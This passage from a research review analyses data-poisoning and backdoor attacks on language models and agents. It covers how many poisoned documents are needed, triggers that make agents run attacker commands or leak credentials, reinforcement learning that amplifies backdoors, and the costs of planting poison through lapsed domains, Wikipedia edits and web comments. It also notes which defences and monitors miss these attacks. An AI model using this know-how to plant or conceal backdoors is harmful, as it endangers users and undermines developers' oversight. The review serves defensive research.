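This is close to g·n when λN is much smaller than 1, so only the count of poisoned documents matters. It is close to (g/λ)·(n/N) when λN is much larger than 1, so only their share matters. Real models don't learn in equal steps, and the gibberish backdoor appeared rather suddenly. Still, the calculation suggests that whether the count or the share matters depends on how quickly clean data erases a backdoor.

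In the German experiments, Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success declined slowly, at a pace that varied with how they had arranged the poisoned data. In one series the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. This fits the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters over the range they tested. It doesn't rule out that clean data would dilute the poison over a much longer run, and Olmo 3's pretraining set is about 21 times the largest one they used.

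Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. With more clean data this mostly stopped, while the real trigger kept working at a slowly declining rate. A tester who tried similar phrases would then have been less likely to notice the backdoor.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune their 72 models, so we can't tell from those runs whether the gibberish backdoor would survive into a finished chatbot. They did test this for the German backdoor, by fine-tuning poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples of simulated safety training in which German questions received English answers. Attack success dropped to nearly 0%, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions.

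That result is encouraging, but the course trained directly against the planted behaviour. Developers do similar training for harmful requests, because they know in advance that they want the model to refuse. They are less likely to have examples that correct gibberish after an unknown phrase, or a planted preference for one brand of printer. This may explain why clean training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments removed the backdoor for harmful requests but left the other three effects in place. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the researchers' own suggestion that the models were too weak would also account for the pattern.

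Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that later reinforcement learning with clean data strengthened backdoors, though they had planted theirs during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of persistence so far. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about half a million short documents, were poison. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. They intended the backdoor to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

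The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an employee's own request without the attacker's help.

The paper's main result is a success rate of about 92% for the largest model. Hu and colleagues let the agent answer each test request 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measures the danger to a company reasonably well, but it isn't comparable with the usual attack success rate, which counts single attempts. The paper's appendix gives both rates.

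| Parameters | File path, one try | File path, 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

A 50.9% chance of success on a single try is still alarming. The rare string did much worse, at 1.8%, and its successes came from a small group of requests. In 32 tries, it succeeded at least once on 10.5% of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance on each try, that figure would be about 44%.

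The gap between the triggers may be due as much to the test requests as to the triggers themselves. The requests with file paths were for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used unrelated tasks and deliberately left out requests for downloads or installation. The poisoned agents almost always behaved normally without a trigger, but this was tested on general terminal tasks and the rare-string tasks, not on setup requests with the company's name removed. It is therefore unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name.

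The backdoor was hard to detect at several points. After pretraining, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and clean ones averaged 58.3%. The rare-string backdoor hardly worked at that stage, with a success rate of 0.4% in 32 tries, but the rate rose to 13.1% after clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. A developer who tested only the base model would probably have missed the backdoor, even if they knew the trigger. Poison that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose also worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise by their format. With the file-path trigger, the success rate in 32 tries was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for transcripts.

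### Half a million documents or 250?

Hu and colleagues also report that the attack still worked at a poison share of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, but the effect was weak. In a single run with one seed, using the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries. At a share of 0.01%, with 20 times as many documents, the 32-try rate was lower, at 0.8%, which the researchers put down to chance.

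The appendix also has five runs with 250 documents, which together cover both triggers and all three sizes, and all had a 0% success rate. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, whose backdoor was simpler and whose documents were about eight times as long. In tokens, their 250 documents correspond more closely to Hu and colleagues' 2,500, which held about 500,000 tokens. Even so, similar amounts of text reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study but almost no malicious commands in Hu and colleagues'. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what the model has to learn and what training comes afterwards.

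The runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string come closest to testing whether the required count is constant for this harder behaviour, because each model's dataset was roughly in proportion to its size. In 32 tries the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, middle and large model. The pattern fits neither a constant count nor a constant share, and with one seed per model it could be mostly noise. The middle model did better here than in the main experiment, where it averaged 4.0% with ten times as many documents.

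This also weakens the claim that larger models are more vulnerable. In the main experiment, attack success rose steadily with model size for both triggers, over three seeds. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the attack that leaked prompts, and Souly and colleagues found hardly any effect of size. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, which is possible, but they are extrapolating from a model of 4 billion parameters.

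Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 processors, and the later training added about 100 processor-hours. At roughly $2 per processor-hour, the rate implied by Olmo 3's training bill, one complete rehearsal of the attack would cost under $4,000, which many attackers could afford. But three such rehearsals with the rare string, identical except for the seed, gave success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%, so a single rehearsal is a poor guide to how often the attack will succeed.

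### False medical claims

Poisoned training data can cause harm without a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US health agency, summarises an experiment that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a public training set, and measured how often models trained on it gave harmful answers. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to raise the risk of medical harm significantly.

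Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted news report, gives figures for false claims about vaccines. With 0.01% of the training data poisoned, more than 10% of the answers contained wrong information, and with 0.001% poisoned, more than 7% were harmful. Cutting the poison tenfold reduced the bad answers by much less than tenfold. Clean models also make medical mistakes, so some of the bad answers presumably had nothing to do with the poison. The increase over a clean model therefore measures the attack better than the 7% does.

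The same report quotes the team's estimate that attacking a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. The team did not train such a model. It applied the share of poisoned data from the smaller experiment to a larger dataset, and 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens is 20 million, or 500 per article. If the number of poisoned articles mattered instead of their share, the attack would need fewer of them, but at a quarter of a cent each the saving would be trivial. The dispute over count and share matters much more for the number of pages an attacker has to get into the training data.

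NYU Langone also reports that common medical benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. The team caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. That figure doesn't measure how much correct advice the check would wrongly flag.

### What an outside attacker would still have to do

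In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that an outsider would have to post comments on 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 documents in. Anthropic argues that getting material into the training set, not the number of documents needed, was already the main obstacle to an attack, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make it longer. It concludes that knowing the number helps defenders more than attackers.

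The poison would then have to survive a longer training process than any of these models went through. Hu and colleagues note that many developers, including Olmo 3's, now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality data, and that nobody knows how this stage would affect a backdoor. Clean data in this stage might weaken the backdoor, as further clean training slowly weakened the German one. But if some of the poison passes as high-quality text, the model might train on it more often than the attacker planned.

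## Experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: count, share and hidden effects

A fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples, so a few hundred poisoned ones can make up a large share of it. Small sets also make experiments cheap enough that a research team can train the same model more than a hundred times and vary the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. Few teams could afford to do this in pretraining.

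### A minimum number of poisoned examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made 161 such runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that works as a software agent. Each poisoned example was a copy of a clean one with the trigger added (a certain date in the system prompt) and an extra command, issued by the agent, that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the trained agent issued the malicious command on at least 90% of triggered requests.

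No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that mark, even when poison made up about 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, and it showed no steady trend with poison share. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% but ended with almost the same training loss, so an attacker couldn't tell from the loss alone whether the attack had worked.

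These runs show that a high share can't make up for a low count. They are weaker evidence that a large clean dataset offers no protection, because the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest. Every run that installed the backdoor had a poison share of at least 19%, far more than an outsider could expect to achieve in a large public dataset.

Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored agents issued the malicious command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 agents stayed within that limit, and a tester could have caught most of the rest without knowing the trigger.

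The threshold differs a good deal between tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) taught agents to leak user information when a trigger appeared. Their shop-assistant agents trained on 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, and adding 80 made the attack succeed 1% of the time, but adding 100 raised the success rate to 97%. Their web-browsing agents trained on 45,000 clean examples and needed at least 225 poisoned ones for any effect, while 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The browsing agents needed more poisoned examples than the shop assistants but a smaller share, so neither the count nor the share carried over from one task to the other.

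The choice of trigger also affected the success rate. At a 5% poisoning rate on the browsing task, one trigger of about 100 tokens worked 98.2% of the time, while another of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Model size had less effect. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack on AI shop assistants succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

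### Coding agents and unfamiliar projects

An attacker also needs the backdoor to work on tasks that differ from the training data. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Kerkoporta*, a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, using coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained the agents on about 2,400 clean coding tasks plus poisoned ones that led the agent to delete the user's files, leak data or open the machine to an attacker. They then tested the agents on held-out tasks of the same type as the training data and on five public software projects not used in training.

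When poisoned examples numbered at most 10% of the clean tasks, the attack never succeeded on unfamiliar projects, though it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. At 25%, or roughly 600 examples, its success rate on unfamiliar projects was 33% to 63%, depending on the model and the attacker's aim. At 50%, or about 1,200 examples, the rate was 84% to 95%. On familiar tasks, it was already above 85% with 25% poisoned examples, so an attacker who tested only on those tasks would badly overestimate the attack's success on unfamiliar projects.

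The percentages compare poisoned examples with the original clean tasks. The researchers also added a clean counterpart for each poisoned example, so the 1,200 poisoned examples made up only a quarter of the final training set. The original clean tasks stayed the same throughout, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share.

The backdoor was visible only in the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting, which mentioned the trigger. When the researchers removed this from the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. A user who read the reasoning would have had a fair chance of noticing the attack, although larger models may be able to learn such a backdoor without that step.

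Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray* on Microsoft's security blog, warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can let an attacker run programs on a user's machine. Needing a minimum number of poisoned examples is a real obstacle only for an attacker who contributes to another developer's dataset. In model poisoning, which Pallakonda and colleagues and Syros and colleagues both study, the attacker runs the training and can easily supply 1,200 poisoned examples.

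### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The poisoned examples in these studies contain the bad behaviour, so a careful reader could in principle find them. That isn't possible with subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this by giving one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and having it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

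The teacher and the student have to start from the same parameters. Presumably the trait shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in small ways that only another copy of the same network can pick up. An attacker must therefore generate the poison with the base model that the victim will later fine-tune. This is easy if the victim starts from an open-weight model and much harder if the base model is private. In either case, data screening is unlikely to catch the poison, because no single list of numbers is suspicious. According to Clarke and colleagues, later work has passed on backdoors and a tendency to cheat at tasks in the same way.

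### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poison more effective. They told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer everything in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the training data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written by the ordinary model for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the trigger name, and never did so for other names.

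The extra training time doesn't explain the difference, because a student that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still gave no German answers. A shortage of poisoned lists doesn't explain it either, since 20 times as many without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time. In a set of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all were clean or all were poisoned.

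The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Another experiment used 600 answers giving outdated bird names as the poison. On their own, they made the model adopt a 19th-century manner in 8% of its answers to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised the figure to 72%. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers found it lenient. A small image classifier behaved similarly. When the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the trigger, its error rate on digits with the trigger, from classes they had not poisoned, rose from 10% to 61%.

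The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming its test criteria under instructions to do so. A model trained on those examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%, but it stayed at about 4% under a normal system prompt.

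Clarke and colleagues explain this as a regression with two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so the poisoned data can't show which one predicts German. Training favours the link that needs the smaller change to the model. They assume that this is the link to the task, since the request and the format fill the whole example while the name is a single word. An ordinary test question contains the name but no list, so the student answers in English. Clean examples have the task without the trait, so adding them rules out the task and leaves the name as the predictor.

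With n poisoned and N clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1/(1 + c/n + c/(a + qN)).

The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. If the tasks match exactly, the trigger's and the task's contributions to the trait are in the ratio (a + N) to c, where N is the number of clean examples. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, that ratio is 1 to 30 without clean data and 67 to 1 with 100,000 clean examples.

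| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Predicted strength | German answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 59% |

The agreement is only suggestive, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration and the predicted strength isn't strictly a rate of answers. The regression correctly implies that unrelated clean data won't help, since q is then zero. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. But the regression can't explain why a different model, with 4 billion parameters, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data.

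### Count or share?

In the same regression, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n) as N grows, so in the limit it depends on the poison count and not the share. An attack with a trigger should therefore need a minimum number of poisoned examples, and then work however much matching clean data is added. Clarke and colleagues found that the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

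Without a trigger, the task is the only feature, and the regression gives the trait a strength of n/(n + N + a) on that task, which is close to the poison share. Clean and poisoned examples give conflicting answers to the same kind of input, so the model cannot fit both. This may be why Phantom Transfer, an attack built on subliminal learning, depends on the poison share, at least to the extent that it works without a trigger.

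The regression also connects Clarke and colleagues' results with SilentCall, although neither team tested this. A model that links the bad behaviour to the task should show it whenever the task comes up. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on the same kind of request as in training, and the agents with too little clean data misbehaved on ordinary requests. Clarke and colleagues tested theirs on unrelated questions, so the misplaced link had no visible effect.

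The regression still doesn't fit some findings. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which a trait without a trigger almost stopped spreading when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher. The regression correctly predicts that the trait would weaken, but only by about a quarter.

Two studies conflict more sharply over very small shares of poisoned data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The largest pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues had one poisoned document for every billion tokens, so almost every batch had none, but the backdoor still appeared. The studies differ in the training stage, the number of parameters they adjusted and the subtlety of the poison, and nobody has isolated which difference explains the conflicting results.

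Clarke and colleagues also cite Rando and Tramèr, who needed to poison about 5% of a model's preference data to plant a backdoor that worked across harmful requests. The share of poisoned data seems to matter here even though the attack uses a trigger, but the threshold could equally be a count of poisoned examples, because it was measured with a fixed amount of clean data. The thresholds in the experiments on shop assistants and coding agents could also be counts, for the same reason.

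Dilution is a poor defence against a backdoor with a trigger, and diluting with similar clean data may be worse than doing nothing. Testing a suspicious batch of examples by training on it alone can also miss a harmful effect that appears only when the batch is part of the full dataset. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where each example came from, so that they can't act as triggers, but have not tried it.

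### Clean rewards that strengthen a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can turn a backdoor that barely exists into a habit. In the common method that Lai and colleagues used, the model answers each question several times and training strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose that a hidden behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, and that the average reward is r₁ with the behaviour and r₀ without it. An answer with the behaviour then beats the average by (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀). Since such answers occur with frequency p, the overall push towards the behaviour is roughly

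p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

Training makes the behaviour more common if it raises the reward, slowly at first and then quickly, and suppresses it if it lowers the reward. Either can happen even when no one has tampered with the developer's rewards.

Lai and colleagues used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to forward the user's question to an outside server controlled by the attacker. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding questions raised the reward. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server for at most 0.2% of questions. After reinforcement learning on clean data, they did so for 40% to 98% of questions like those in training and 13% to 30% of held-out questions.

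The rate rose as the formula suggests. In one Qwen run, it stayed at zero for 144 training steps and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku's rate began to rise after about 40 steps. A second Qwen model, fine-tuned with less poison, never developed the behavior in 600 steps, so the attacker needs a minimum amount of poison here too.

A version with a trigger was harder to spot. After reinforcement learning, Qwen contacted the server for about 30% of held-out questions that contained the trigger and for none of the others. For Claude Haiku, the rates were about 73% with the trigger and 7% without.

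The server could also change what the model said when the server wasn't in use. Lai and colleagues had the server add praise for one brand of 3D printer to its answers. Qwen's rate of recommending that brand rose from 7% to 68% on questions it had not seen in training. When they replaced the praise with insecure code, the rate of insecure code rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned model. The advertising failed on Claude Haiku, which recognised the text as promotional and refused to copy it.

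The set-up favoured the attacker. Lai and colleagues loaded the server with the correct answer to every question in training and evaluation, the models had internet access during training, and the server stayed available throughout. The researchers consider the attack hard to carry out in practice. A developer could block it by cutting off outside connections during reinforcement learning.

Backdoors that don't affect the reward seem to survive reinforcement learning unchanged. Syros and colleagues briefly trained their poisoned coding agents with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to repair the general skills that poisoning had damaged. The attack success rate went from 95% to 96% in the smaller model and stayed at 84% in the larger one.

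The repair was less complete than the paper's summary suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% with poisoning and recovered to 40.9% after the repair. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there. It came close to its original level only when runs that hit the time limit were excluded. A user who compared the repaired larger model with the original on that benchmark would have seen a clear loss.

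### Poison that a training agent collects

Developers increasingly let a strong agent explore websites and tools, then train a cheaper one on records of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this without access to the dataset. They hid instructions in a tool's output and in web pages. Some of the exploring agents followed the instructions, and the records of them doing so went into the training data.

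Training on 200 poisoned records, or 5% of the set, made the shop assistants follow the hidden instructions every time they met them, up from 17% before training. For browsing agents, 1,242 poisoned records, or 2.3% of the set, raised the rate from 41% to 92%. The browsing agents were already fairly easy to hijack, and training made this known weakness much worse.

The researchers also tested whether a developer could remove a backdoor with clean data. They took models trained with poison equivalent to 25% or 50% of the training data and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The shop-assistant models, now tested on airline customer-service tasks, still carried out the attack more than 90% of the time, and the browsing agents did so every time. Souly and colleagues removed their German backdoor by fine-tuning, but they used examples that countered it directly. Clean examples that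 never contain the trigger do little to train the model to respond to it differently.

### Three kinds of defence

Boisvert and colleagues screened the data with four ready-made safety models. When they had put poison directly into the dataset, no screen caught more than 8% of it. The screen with the highest recall also flagged 52% of the clean shop data, because it reacted to customers' addresses and card numbers. One screen caught 69% of the records with hidden web instructions and raised no false alarms. That would still leave about 380 poisoned records, more than the 225 that had some effect in the earlier browsing experiment. The researchers infer from this that the attack would survive screening, but they did not test this by training a model on the remaining data.

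Monitoring the agent as it worked gave inconsistent results. GPT-5 mini, judging each action, caught every attack on the browsing tasks without a false alarm. On the airline tasks, it caught none and flagged 89% of the legitimate actions. The larger GPT-5 caught less than a third of the attacks in either setting. Such agents routinely contact outside services, so the judge has to determine whether the user's request called for it.

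A third defence compares the fine-tuned model's parameters with those of the base model and looks for inputs that activate the differences in unusual ways. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of the clean airline tasks and all of the clean browsing tasks, so it barely distinguished attacks from clean tasks. Boisvert and colleagues blame the clean data they used to define normal behaviour, which did not resemble the test tasks closely enough.

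Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a monitor in which a small classifier checks every command and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which reads the conversation. On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the rest. However, the malicious ones were all the same command in many contexts, and the classifier alone rated every one as critical, so a less obvious command might well get through.

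In the standard tests, none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload, so reading them would not have revealed it. When the researchers showed the original model the same conversation, including the upload, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The poisoned agents had learned this omission from training examples in which the reply left out the extra command.

Records of reinforcement learning were no easier to audit. Lai and colleagues ran a standard safety filter on 409 responses from Claude Haiku's training. It flagged 13, none of which had contacted the attacker's server. A language model acting as auditor flagged 22 responses in a similar sample, and only one was a real case. The filter and the auditor were both looking for other kinds of harm, and Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have noticed the calls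 to the server.

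## Measurements of the open web and model repositories: what it costs to get poison in

To poison a model, an outsider must first get text or images into data that somebody else collects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were among the first to examine this step closely, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggested this was partly because earlier research had ignored how the poison would get in.

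### Lapsed domains and encyclopedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses, usually with captions. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain on one of these lists can poison that dataset.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of the images in another dataset, COYO-700M, even on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed before it was finished.

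The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To estimate how many people that is, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the buyer of a domain, who can change its pictures but not their captions, could still poison a model. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and used it to train a model that matches images to text. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a second test, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a harmless image, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. The attacker needed pictures with suitable captions, so the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 for the domains,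 which is a better guide to the cost of a working attack than $60.

Wikipedia is open to a different attack, in which someone edits an article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Developers train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any malicious edit that was still in the article when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time of copying to within about half an hour. From past editing records, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

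The 6.5% figure is the average chance that a single edit gets in. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits. The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which would probably stop most attackers well before then. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so nobody has measured how much these obstacles matter.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains in this way. In a set of 3.3 million images, one domain had a new owner and was serving different pictures, but these were only advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M, where they could check only a sample of the millions of domains with altered images.

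The researchers warned the maintainers, who then added a cryptographic hash for each image to six of the datasets. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes. The most popular download tool gained an option to check these hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

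### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker who buys lapsed domains or edits Wikipedia can reach only a small part of a modern language model's training text. Most of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores copies of web pages, so buying a domain can't change the copies already archived. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pool of text behind Olmo 3, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

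Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reach this larger pool by posting comments on other people's websites. They split the chance that a comment ends up in the training data into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4%. They took saved copies of those pages, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the program that Olmo 3's developers used to extract plain text from web pages. The new text survived in 71.9% of cases.

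The third part covers the filters used for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%, and the whole product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would therefore need about 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. At the 0.15% inclusion chance given in the paper's introduction, the number would be about 167,000.

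An "attempt" here means picking a page from the crawl, and most attempts would fail because the page has no comment system. Only about 6,500 of 190,000 pages would have one, so an attacker would have to post far fewer than 190,000 comments.

In other respects, the estimate overstates the attacker's chances. It counts every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, but in a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) accepted comments without an account. If the same proportion held in the first sample, an attacker without accounts would have about a 0.03% chance of inclusion and would need more than 800,000 attempts. That is still within Graf and colleagues' range of 100,000 to a million.

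For ethical reasons, the researchers tested automatic posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. Real sites may have spam filters, posting limits and moderators who delete what gets through, and the 0.13% figure does not account for these obstacles. The attacker would also have to post before the crawler arrived, without knowing which pages it would visit.

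Even a page that passes every filter may not reach the model, since Olmo 3's developers left part of their pool unused. Other companies use different crawlers and filters, which could raise or lower the odds that a page reaches the model.

The wording of the comment had little effect on whether a page passed the filters, because they evaluate the whole page and a few lines at the bottom seldom change the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with the planted text. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate.

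Advertisements did not work as a way to get poison into Common Crawl's data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Almost all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. When the researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside isolated frames that text extraction can't read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

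### Are 250 comments enough?

The figure of 190,000 attempts is based on a target of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged about 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments of this length in the training data, which would take more than six million attempts.

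Nobody has tested directly whether the amount of poison an attack needs should be counted in documents or in tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect from 100,000 poisoned tokens, eight times as many as 250 short comments would supply, which gives some reason to doubt that the comments would be enough.

The kind of poison also matters. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced gibberish, but some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues rewrote about 300 poisoned pages of each kind this way, random characters survived on only 1.2% of the pages, while claims that one product was better than another survived on 65.3%. When the poison paired a trigger with harmful answers, the answers survived in 70% of cases but the trigger in only 6.7%.

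Rewriting would therefore seriously hinder the type of attack for which the 250-document threshold is known. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would need about 15 million attempts to get gibberish included 250 times, by the same calculation. For false claims, the number would rise only to about 285,000, but no experiment has shown that 250 short claims are enough to change a model's answers.

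### What the comments did to models

To measure the effect of such claims, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations. They tested each model on pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded how often it gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's choice. Unpoisoned models did so 51% to 57% of the time.

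The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
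| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At 0.001% poison, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size. Larger models aren't necessarily easier to influence, because they also trained on more poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share amounted to 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

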